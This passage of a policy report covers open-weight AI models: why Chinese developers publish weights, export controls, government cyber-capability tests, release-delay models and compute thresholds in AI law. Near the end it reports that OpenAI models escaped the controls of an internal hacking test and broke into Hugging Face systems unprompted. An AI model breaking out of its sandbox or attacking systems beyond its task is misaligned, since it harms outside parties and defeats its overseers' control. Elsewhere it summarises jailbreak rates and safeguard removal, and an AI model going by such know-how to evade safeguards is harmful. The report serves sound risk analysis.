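These download numbers measure developers' interest better than they measure use. A program that fetches a model every time it restarts can add thousands of downloads, while a ministry that downloads a model once and runs it for years adds one.

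### Why Chinese developers give their models away

Publishing a finished model costs almost nothing, and a developer behind the leaders loses little income by doing it. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, said in March 2024 that a company with a leading model would probably be irrational to give it away, but that a lagging company's model had no value unless the company gave it away. Moonshot's models were still closed at the time.

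Kotasthane and colleagues, who collected Yang's remarks, also suggest that Chinese companies can afford to give their models away because training them is cheap. Their main evidence is the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1, but that figure covers only the last step, which turned V3 into R1. A company that spends $200 million on a model presumably expects something in return.

Alibaba can earn back what it spends on open models by renting out computing power. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, says open models increase demand for computing. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34 percent in the year to September 2025, though it is unclear how much of that growth came from its Qwen models. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business, so they serve clients using other companies' computers or the clients' own. At least 72 Chinese local government agencies were using adapted DeepSeek models by March 2025.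 Meinhardt and colleagues think it is too early to tell how profitable these approaches will be.

State strategy is a third explanation. China's government has promoted open-source AI since 2017 and uses open models in diplomacy with poorer countries. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping announced a 29-country organisation for cooperation on AI. But DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before its V3 model drew attention, so the government probably encouraged a practice that companies had already begun.

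Kotasthane and colleagues reject another theory, that Chinese developers lack the chips to serve many users and publish weights so that others will do it for them. They note that Alibaba has more computing power than any other Chinese cloud company and publishes the most models, and that Meta published its models without facing any export controls. They also point to idle capacity in Chinese data centres.

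Alibaba has a cloud business to promote and would publish models anyway, so a chip shortage can't be the only reason Chinese companies publish theirs, though it could still matter to smaller ones. The claim that computing capacity is idle is also hard to reconcile with Chinese companies' large orders for Nvidia's H20, a chip best suited to running models.

Publishing may also help with recruitment. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said it earns the company respect. Luong says popular open models help new companies attract staff and investors. The evidence is mostly what founders say about themselves.

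The commercial reasons for publishing weights have the best support. A company that is behind has little to lose by publishing and may sell something else as a result. If these are the main reasons, we would expect a company that takes the lead to stop publishing. The closest test so far is Moonshot, which still published the weights of K3.1 Pro after the model ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index.

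### The "two loops" argument

Luong argues that open release strengthens China in two ways that reinforce each other. In one of them, the digital loop, developers adapt a published model, other companies learn from the results, and the next model is better. For example, ByteDance built a small video-captioning model on top of one of Alibaba's models, and it became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025.

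Cheap models let manufacturers use AI in more factories, warehouses and robots. This creates a physical loop, in which using the models produces data that nobody can collect from the web, and the data improve the models. Most of these models are small, so American limits on advanced chips hardly affect them. China could then gain an advantage in industry even if its best models stayed behind the leading ones.

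The evidence is much stronger for the digital loop, where downloads and derivatives are public. One of the few measured examples of the physical loop is a factory in Guangdong that saves about $140,000 a year by using cameras and AI to inspect products. Luong also reports that China's data are scattered and that privacy law restricts sharing. A factory's data help only the factory unless it shares them with a developer.

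The physical loop is also an opportunity for other countries. A German or South Korean manufacturer can download the same model, train it on its own production data and keep the result. China has more factories, but its developers cannot restrict the benefits of a published model to China.

### What happens if the publishing stops

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), would exempt technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. China would ban exports of AI that writes malicious code and require licences for AI that helps find software flaws. The state news agency Xinhua reports that open-source releases would get licences almost automatically.

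Under China's proposal, companies could sell foreign customers online access to a restricted model without a licence but would need one to install the model abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until the final rules arrive, companies have to register such exports. DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so by 22 October, according to a state-linked account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Z.ai also released the weights of its newest model that month, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

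The proposal has not visibly slowed releases so far, but it would let officials slow them later by refusing licences. Officials have also considered going further. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) describes talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about new limits. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Kotasthane and colleagues expect gradual restrictions from late 2028, such as a six-month delay before developers can release their best models' weights. They think that by then Beijing will have fewer developers to coordinate and more foreign customers will depend on Chinese cloud services.

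Companies may also stop releasing open models for their own reasons. Meta has backed away from them, and Luong cites reports from 2025 that it might keep its next flagship closed. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed in April 2026 but remains one of the most active publishers of open models.

If every Chinese developer stopped releasing models, other countries would keep the ones they already had. They could get new ones from American companies, whose best open-weight model is about three months further behind the leading models than Moonshot's is. That gap could grow, because some American developers rely on Chinese models to build their own.

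### Chips, electricity and hidden flaws

If smaller developers trail the leaders by only a short time, AI capability spreads to more countries than power does, because running a large model takes many chips. Even at half a byte per parameter, one copy of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, fills the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips.

Serving a whole country takes far more computing power. Suppose a government wants to give ten million office workers one AI agent each, and each chip can run ten agents. The country would need a million chips. If each chip costs $40,000 and uses one kilowatt, including cooling, they would cost $40 billion and use a gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. All countries other than the United States and China together had about 10 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 dataset.

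Luong cites Nvidia researchers who found that small models can do most of the routine work of AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost. If the number of chips needed fell by as much, the same country would need 33,000 to 100,000. It could also rent chips abroad, but then it would depend on a foreign cloud company instead of a foreign developer. Huawei already offers DeepSeek's models through its cloud service in South Africa.

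Downloaded models can also have faults that are hard to see. Chinese developers have to follow their government's rules on content, and some of the resulting censorship stays in the weights. Meinhardt and colleagues report that users can remove it fairly easily. They also cite CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as vulnerable to jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) as comparable American ones. Nobody has verified a deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI model. Running a model on local computers keeps data out of China, but it doesn't fix weaknesses in the model.

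### What a middle-sized power can do

A country that rents the best model and keeps an open-weight one in reserve loses only the difference between them if a supplier cuts it off. How much that is depends on the lag. If the length of task a model can finish doubles every seven months, as METR found, then

reserve model's task length / best model's task length = 2^(−lag in months / 7)

| Lag | Task length compared with the best model |
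|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% |
| 6 months | 55% |
| 12 months | 30% |
| 24 months | 9% |

Under a three-month lag, a cut-off like the one in June would be a nuisance. A middle-sized country would then have little reason to spend $200 million on a near-frontier model that would soon be out of date. It would do better to buy chips and electricity, and to employ people who can test and adapt models. It should rent from more than one supplier and keep copies of good open-weight models from more than one country. Kotasthane and colleagues similarly advise India to avoid dependence on either American or Chinese technology, and to specialise in applications, data and fine-tuning.

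If the reserve model were two years behind, it would still be good enough for routine work, such as summarising documents, but not for the longest projects. It would then be worth bargaining for access to the best models, perhaps by offering a leading developer sites and electricity for data centres in return for guaranteed access. The guarantee would hold only as long as the developer's government allowed it.

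Countries could also train a model together. Ten of them could split a $200 million training run for $20 million each, though they would have to repeat it often and would probably still trail the leaders. Joint training makes more sense as insurance against losing access to both American and Chinese models than as a way to compete with them.

A government that does not know how long a lag it will face can still afford a small training programme. Chip time for a model like Prelude 9B costs little relative to a national budget, and the team that trains it would know how to keep improving old open-weight models if developers stopped releasing new ones.

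## How long before dangerous capabilities reach everyone?

Open-weight models now match the hacking ability of the best closed models after about four to seven months. That interval is the preparation window, the time defenders have before anyone can use the capability without the developer's safeguards. During a similar governance window, only a few companies have the capability, so lawmakers can still cover it with rules for those companies. Both windows close permanently when a developer publishes the weights of a model with that capability.

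### Why a release is permanent

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests and ban customers. It can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. None of this works on a model that someone else has downloaded. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that people can copy the weights, pass them on and run them on private computers. They can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

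Closed models have weaknesses too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 and found hundreds of jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request. But Google and xAI can fix those models for every user at once.

A model with published weights can still be too large to run on a laptop. One copy of Kimi K3 needs about ten data-centre chips, so most attackers would have to rent them, and a cloud company might notice. But that obstacle does not last long. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

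### What AISI measured in July 2026

Hacking is the best capability to study because government testers have measured it repeatedly. For its July study, AISI gave models 70 short tasks. The easiest 18 needed only some technical background, while the hardest eight needed the skills of someone with at least ten years of cybersecurity experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

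AISI also tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself on a simulated network. One of these networks, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking.

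The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A full attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. These figures use the developers' list prices, but AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so real costs may differ.

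An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if V4 Pro sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls.

AISI has only a few simulated networks, so it gives them less weight than the short tasks. The networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-defended company. A model that stalls may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may be bad at following a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

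### Kimi K3 and the jump in April

When Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, they showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that it could not predict from its July figures whether open-weight models would reproduce those jumps as quickly.

Kimi K3 was the first test of this. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest closed models but above GLM-5.2. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Those models gained the ability to run any code on the target, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did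 so in none.

On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. With only ten attempts to go on, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. Against a real company, failed attempts might also alert the defenders.

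UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, an option ordinary customers don't have. K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. For a criminal with no special access, the gap in usable hacking ability was therefore smaller than the gap in scores.

K3 could be far below the best models in July and still be only a few months behind, because those models had improved so much in April. Later results suggest that the lag, measured in months, has not grown. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in October on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests.

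On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. The two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger security, and neither completed AISI's hardest network. K3.1 Pro did not refuse any requests. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

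| Tests | Open-weight model | Closed models it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, through most of 2025 | several | several | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | best models 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026, new networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | about 5 months |

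The last lag runs from June to 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed broadly the same since July. Defenders have about as much time as before, but the capability that then becomes public is far greater.

### How Anthropic used the window

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it released the model to a restricted group and announced a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the company said the model was too powerful for general release. In its announcement, Anthropic predicted that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate" and that the consequences could be severe.

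Mythos Preview's lead was disputed at first. Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons used an older version of the model, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. Many of the tests were also too easy to show a difference between the two. On harder tests, the April version was much better at developing attacks. In May, a newer version completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and became the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network.

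The defenders' work became most visible in October. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a flood of announcements of critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, a platform for software developers, which some people called "Black October". More people and money went into repairing the flaws, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that emergency response teams were under strain.

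A rise in announced security flaws is partly good news, because someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it. It is hard to say how many of these flaws were found with Mythos, since defenders also had GPT-5.5 and good open-weight models. Fixes also carry a risk. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) found that open-weight models can turn a fix into a working attack before users receive the update.

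Open-weight developers can also delay how soon a model's capabilities reach everyone. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights while it finished its safety work, according to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

It is unclear whether the restricted release of Mythos was necessary. Earlier in the autumn, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level to Mythos, and there was little public sign of disaster. Lambert expected more attacks as existing trends accelerated, but not a new kind of catastrophe. Finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, and the other steps take work.

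After Black October, Lambert largely stood by this view, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive period of turbulence. GLM-5.3 is also ambiguous evidence, because defenders had been working with Mythos-level models for months before its weights came out. Limited harm in the autumn could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that this head start had worked.

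### Biology

Much less is known about the lag in biology. The Next Web reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks and none of the biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI could not complete that test.

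Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A weaker model that answers is more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses. An open model that trails a closed one by a few months in test scores could therefore be just as dangerous in the hands of someone who cannot get past the closed model's safeguards.

Test scores are also a weaker guide to real harm in biology than in hacking. A hacking test can show whether an attack works, while a biology test mostly measures what a model knows. Making a dangerous pathogen also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, which a downloaded model does not supply. The danger may therefore grow more slowly than the scores, though a mistake about biology could lead to far more deaths than one about hacking.

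### Fixed thresholds and moving contests

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target covers whichever models are best at the time. A fixed-capability target covers a particular level of ability, such as enough to help a novice attack a power grid or make a known pathogen. Once the first model reaches a fixed level, the cost of reaching it keeps falling, so every follower that keeps improving eventually gets there.

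Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year. Governments could start by guarding a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed level of AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective each year.

A harm is bounded, in Fogelson and colleagues' sense, if it requires only a fixed level of capability. Other harms depend on being better than the opponent, and for those the leaders' advantage can last.

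Much of hacking is a contest between attackers and defenders. A defender with today's best model can look for the flaws that a follower's model will be able to find in six months, and fix them first. Suppose the software a country depends on has 1,000 such flaws, and defenders repair 30 percent of the remaining ones each month:

flaws left after t months = 1,000 × 0.7^t

| Preparation window | Flaws left |
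|---|---|
| 3 months | 343 |
| 6 months | 118 |
| 12 months | 14 |

Doubling the window from three months to six removes about two-thirds of the flaws that would remain after three. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and leaving fewer than one would take a window of more than 19 months. Some organisations also never install the updates. An attacker needs only the ability to exploit an old flaw to threaten them, so the danger to them begins at a fixed level of capability, even though the wider contest between attackers and defenders has no such threshold.

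A six-month window helps defenders much less in biology than in software, where they can send out updates. A better model may help design a vaccine, but somebody still has to test it, manufacture it and give it to people.

### A model of who gets delayed

Withholding a model also keeps it from many defenders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a mathematical model of this trade-off. It compares four policies:

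- controlled access, with the model staying on the developer's servers or behind an approval process
- early access for selected defenders, followed by public release
- immediate release of the weights with safeguards that a skilled user can remove
- immediate release with minimal restrictions

Three groups then use what they can get. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may steal the model, distill it or find an equivalent. Ordinary defenders have fewer ways to get such a model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is public.

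If a group needs m years on average to find a substitute, and its chance of finding one stays constant over time, then

chance of still having no substitute after t years = e^(−t / m)

Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated adversaries take 1.05 years on average to get an equivalent model, and defenders 1.43 years. If the model were withheld for one year, 39 percent of the sophisticated adversaries and 50 percent of the defenders would still have no equivalent. Publishing it at the start would therefore have helped a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated adversaries. It would also have helped nearly all the opportunistic attackers, who had no other way to get such a model.

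Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm opportunistic attackers do, how often safeguards deter them, and how well defenders use the model. The baseline assumes that safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13 percent less useful for defence.

Early access works only if defenders finish putting protection in place before adversaries get a substitute and before the public release. If no public release is planned, the model gives a simple result for the chance of that:

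chance of success = a / (a + d)

Here a is the average time adversaries need and d is the average time defenders need.

| Defenders' average time | Adversaries need 6 months on average | Adversaries need 3 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 86% | 75% |
| 6 months | 50% | 33% |
| 24 months | 20% | 11% |

Early access helps a browser company that can fix and ship software within a month, even when the lag is short, but it does little for a hospital group that needs two years to replace old equipment, however carefully the developer chooses its partners.

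In the baseline case, the best policy is early access for 1.72 years, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, because the model caps the early-access window at two years and the result is close to that cap. The values are illustrative, so Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Release with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, early access in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and minimal restrictions in 7 percent.

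These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the assumptions. Controlled access wins in only 2.5 percent of cases when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38 percent when it is in the highest. Allowing more extreme values for every assumption raises the overall share to 32 percent of all cases. The model supports restriction if one expects many casual attackers and severe, permanent losses, and release if one expects volunteers around the world to find and fix flaws.

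The measured lags suggest that the baseline overestimates how long adversaries need to catch up. It assumes more than a year, but open-weight models have recently matched closed ones at hacking in four to seven months.

Commey also treats each group's search as independent, which is a more basic problem. When Moonshot publishes a model as good as the one an American company is withholding, all three groups get it on the same day. Withholding the American model for longer then protects nobody from that level of capability, but it may still deprive defenders of a useful tool. Withholding a model can therefore help only until another company publishes the weights of an equally good one.

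### Restriction and resilience

Supporters of strict nonproliferation want to keep dangerous models out of malicious hands indefinitely. They usually propose tracking advanced chips, guarding the weights and building safeguards into the models. They argue that a single attack with an engineered disease could kill millions of people, so society cannot rely on learning from its mistakes.

The practical objection to restrictions is that too many developers can now reach the same capability. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restrictions become less feasible as the number of advanced developers grows, and that they block beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though governments could control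 a physical material, uranium. Governments could restrict AI chips, but they would have to do so far more tightly to stop people from running a finished model than from training a new one.

Toner proposes treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For hacking, that could mean helping power and water companies rebuild their security, putting the newest models into defensive software and planning for recovery after a large attack. For biology, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and building factories that can produce vaccines quickly. Many of these measures don't involve AI, and they would also help against attackers who don't use it.

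This approach still allows some restriction. Toner supports keeping new capabilities private for months or years to lengthen the buffer. Forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier would also lengthen it, because preparation could begin before any model has them.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) go further and want to put resilience at the centre of AI policy. They call it the most neglected defence and expect highly capable models to remain widely available. But they also argue that people and organisations adapt much more slowly than AI improves. If so, many organisations will not be ready within four to seven months, which is a problem for their plan. Papadatos similarly argues that hospitals cannot change their defences in a week, though a ransomware gang can change its tactics that quickly.

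Attackers also need time to build a new capability into their work, and defenders can use open-weight models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and that Cisco has released open-weight models for finding flaws in code. These examples show that open weights have some defensive value, but one company's success is weak evidence about whether defenders as a whole gain more than attackers.

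Toner admits that adaptation could fail if AI advances so fast that several new dangers arrive at once, or if somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking. The argument is about people misusing AI, and Toner is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

For hacking, the evidence favours a short restriction combined with fast repairs. The leading developers can withhold a model for a few months, which defenders can use to fix software flaws if they move quickly. Longer restrictions would need the cooperation of every developer close behind, including Chinese ones. China's proposed export licences for AI that finds software flaws might provide some of that cooperation, but the Chinese government intends to approve open-source releases almost automatically.

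The case for longer restriction is stronger in biology, because defences take years to build and the possible losses are much larger. Restriction is also harder to carry out, since the same smaller developers publish the same general-purpose models. Controls on DNA orders and laboratory materials look more durable than controls on model weights, because they still work after a model is public.

The lag in hacking has been fairly steady, so defenders can at least estimate when they need to be ready. If it stays at four to seven months, anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as the best closed models of November 2026 between March and June 2027. Because the lag is shorter than a year, an organisation that needs a year to replace its old systems would have to start before the next dangerous model exists.

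## Can rules aimed at the largest developers still work?

Rules for the largest developers can still help governments learn of new dangers early, because these developers usually reach a new capability first. But the rules cannot contain a capability once smaller developers have it. The main legal tool, the compute threshold, also leaves out some smaller developers, including the maker of a model that scores about as well as GPT-5.

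### Why lawmakers count compute

Lawmakers want to put heavy duties on the few companies whose models might be dangerous without burdening everyone else. Other industries have similar rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, points out that American banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve.

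Training compute has practical advantages as a dividing line. A developer can estimate it before training starts and so know in advance which rules will apply, whereas test scores are available only after training and user counts only after release. Researchers also have fairly standard ways of measuring compute, and the company that runs the data centre could check the developer's figure.

Compute was also a reasonable guide to capability in 2023, when the European Union chose its threshold. GPT-4, the best model that spring, had used about twice the amount of compute above which extra duties apply.

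### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer has to test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to developers of open-weight models and to foreign developers that offer their models in Europe.

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A law amending the Act had taken effect a few days earlier. It delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not roll back any already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, so the threshold apparently remains at 10²⁵.

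California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its line ten times higher, at 10²⁶. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, shows that the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The law has two levels:

- Every developer above the line must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger, it has 24 hours to tell the authorities.
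- A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates, must publish and follow a safety framework. It must assess catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

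SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The act uses the same threshold as SB 53, 10²⁶ operations, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, also tried to reach developers behind the leading ones. It covered models that a developer had distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. DeepSeek's V3 cost slightly more than that to train, but New York would first have had to prove that DeepSeek had distilled it from a frontier model.

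### Kimi K2.5

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, shows how much weaker the link between compute and capability has become. The table lists Epoch AI's compute estimates and Epoch Capabilities Index scores for eight models. It applies today's thresholds to all eight, including those that predate the laws.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Above EU line? | Above California line? |
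|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 | yes | yes |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 | yes | no |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 | yes | no |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 122–126 | yes | no |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 145 | yes | no |
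| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | no | no |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 145 | no | no |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | no | no |

Kimi K2.5 scored at least 22 points higher than GPT-4 with less than a third of the compute. It came within two points of GPT-5, well inside the margin of error, with perhaps an eleventh of the compute. Grok 4 scored slightly lower than K2.5 with perhaps 86 times the compute. Moonshot could have used 70 percent more compute on K2.5 and stayed below the EU's compute threshold.

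California's threshold appears too high to cover even some leading models. If Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training compute is right, the model fell below the threshold. But OpenAI has not published the figure, so outsiders can't be sure.

It is harder to tell whether Moonshot's newer K3 crosses the EU's line. If the company trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the model would cross the line by using more than about 83 billion parameters, or 3 percent of its total, on each token. A regulator would need Moonshot's records to know whether it did.

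Compute thresholds can also affect small companies that build on other developers' models. Cursor said that K2.5 accounted for about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, which puts the total at about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cursor, a fairly small American company, would therefore have crossed the EU's threshold by improving a model whose original developer had stayed below it.

### Should the threshold fall, rise or stay put?

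A threshold of 10²⁶ would cover one of the seven developers in the table, 10²⁵ would cover four, and 4 × 10²⁴ would cover all seven. So the EU could reach Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek by lowering its line by 60 percent. It would have to keep lowering it, though, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. With the 2.8-fold annual gain that Gundlach and colleagues assume, the line would have to move like this to stay at the same capability:

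threshold after t years = 10²⁵ / 2.8^t

| Years | Threshold (FLOP) | Chip time at DeepSeek's cost per FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | $17 million |
| 1 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | $6 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | $770,000 |
| 5 | 5.8 × 10²² | $98,000 |

After three years, the law would cover Prelude 9B, the European consortium's small open model, which is far behind the frontier. After five, it would cover many university projects. A falling threshold is set as if every developer used the best methods, so it covers more and more models that are inefficient and harmless.

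A rising threshold, by contrast, would cover too few developers. If it grew fivefold a year, roughly as fast as the leaders' training compute has grown, it would keep covering the same few companies and never cover a follower with a tenth of their compute.

Most political pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. MLex reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted it higher to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving developers a way to argue that their model should not count. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026). Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the existing threshold within months.

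If the threshold stays fixed, followers do eventually cross it, but late. Suppose a follower has a tenth of a leader's compute and both grow fivefold a year. The follower crosses any fixed line this long after the leader:

ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months

Open-weight models match the leading models' hacking skills after four to seven months. Their developers would then have the same capability without the same duties for the next 10 to 13 months. The actual delay before those duties apply can be much longer, since K2.5 was still below the EU's threshold 34 months after GPT-4 was released above it.

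### The case for keeping thresholds

SB 53 leaves smaller developers out on purpose. Its stated aim is to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also says that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state might then need another law.

There is a good argument for applying rules to the leading developers first. Months before K2.5, larger models had already done almost everything it could do. If the leaders have to test their models and report what goes wrong, governments learn what followers' models will soon be able to do, and defenders can make better use of the preparation window.

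Some dangers also appear inside a leading company before any release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models escaped the controls around an internal hacking test. They broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's research systems, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. California's reporting rules for internal use suit this kind of risk.

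The EU can also cover models below its compute threshold. Bommasani and colleagues list the Act's other criteria, which include test results, the size of the dataset and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to a risky model that the threshold has missed. The Commission could use these powers on a model like K2.5, so the rules could still work despite the weak threshold if officials are willing to act.

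Bommasani and colleagues concluded that compute thresholds "should not be used alone". They note that different kinds of model use very different amounts of compute, that better algorithms quickly make a threshold obsolete, and that compute does not measure how widely people use a model. Developers are also moving compute from training to inference, and distillation makes compute harder to count. If lawmakers do use compute, Bommasani and colleagues recommend it as an easy first filter to find developers who may need a closer look.

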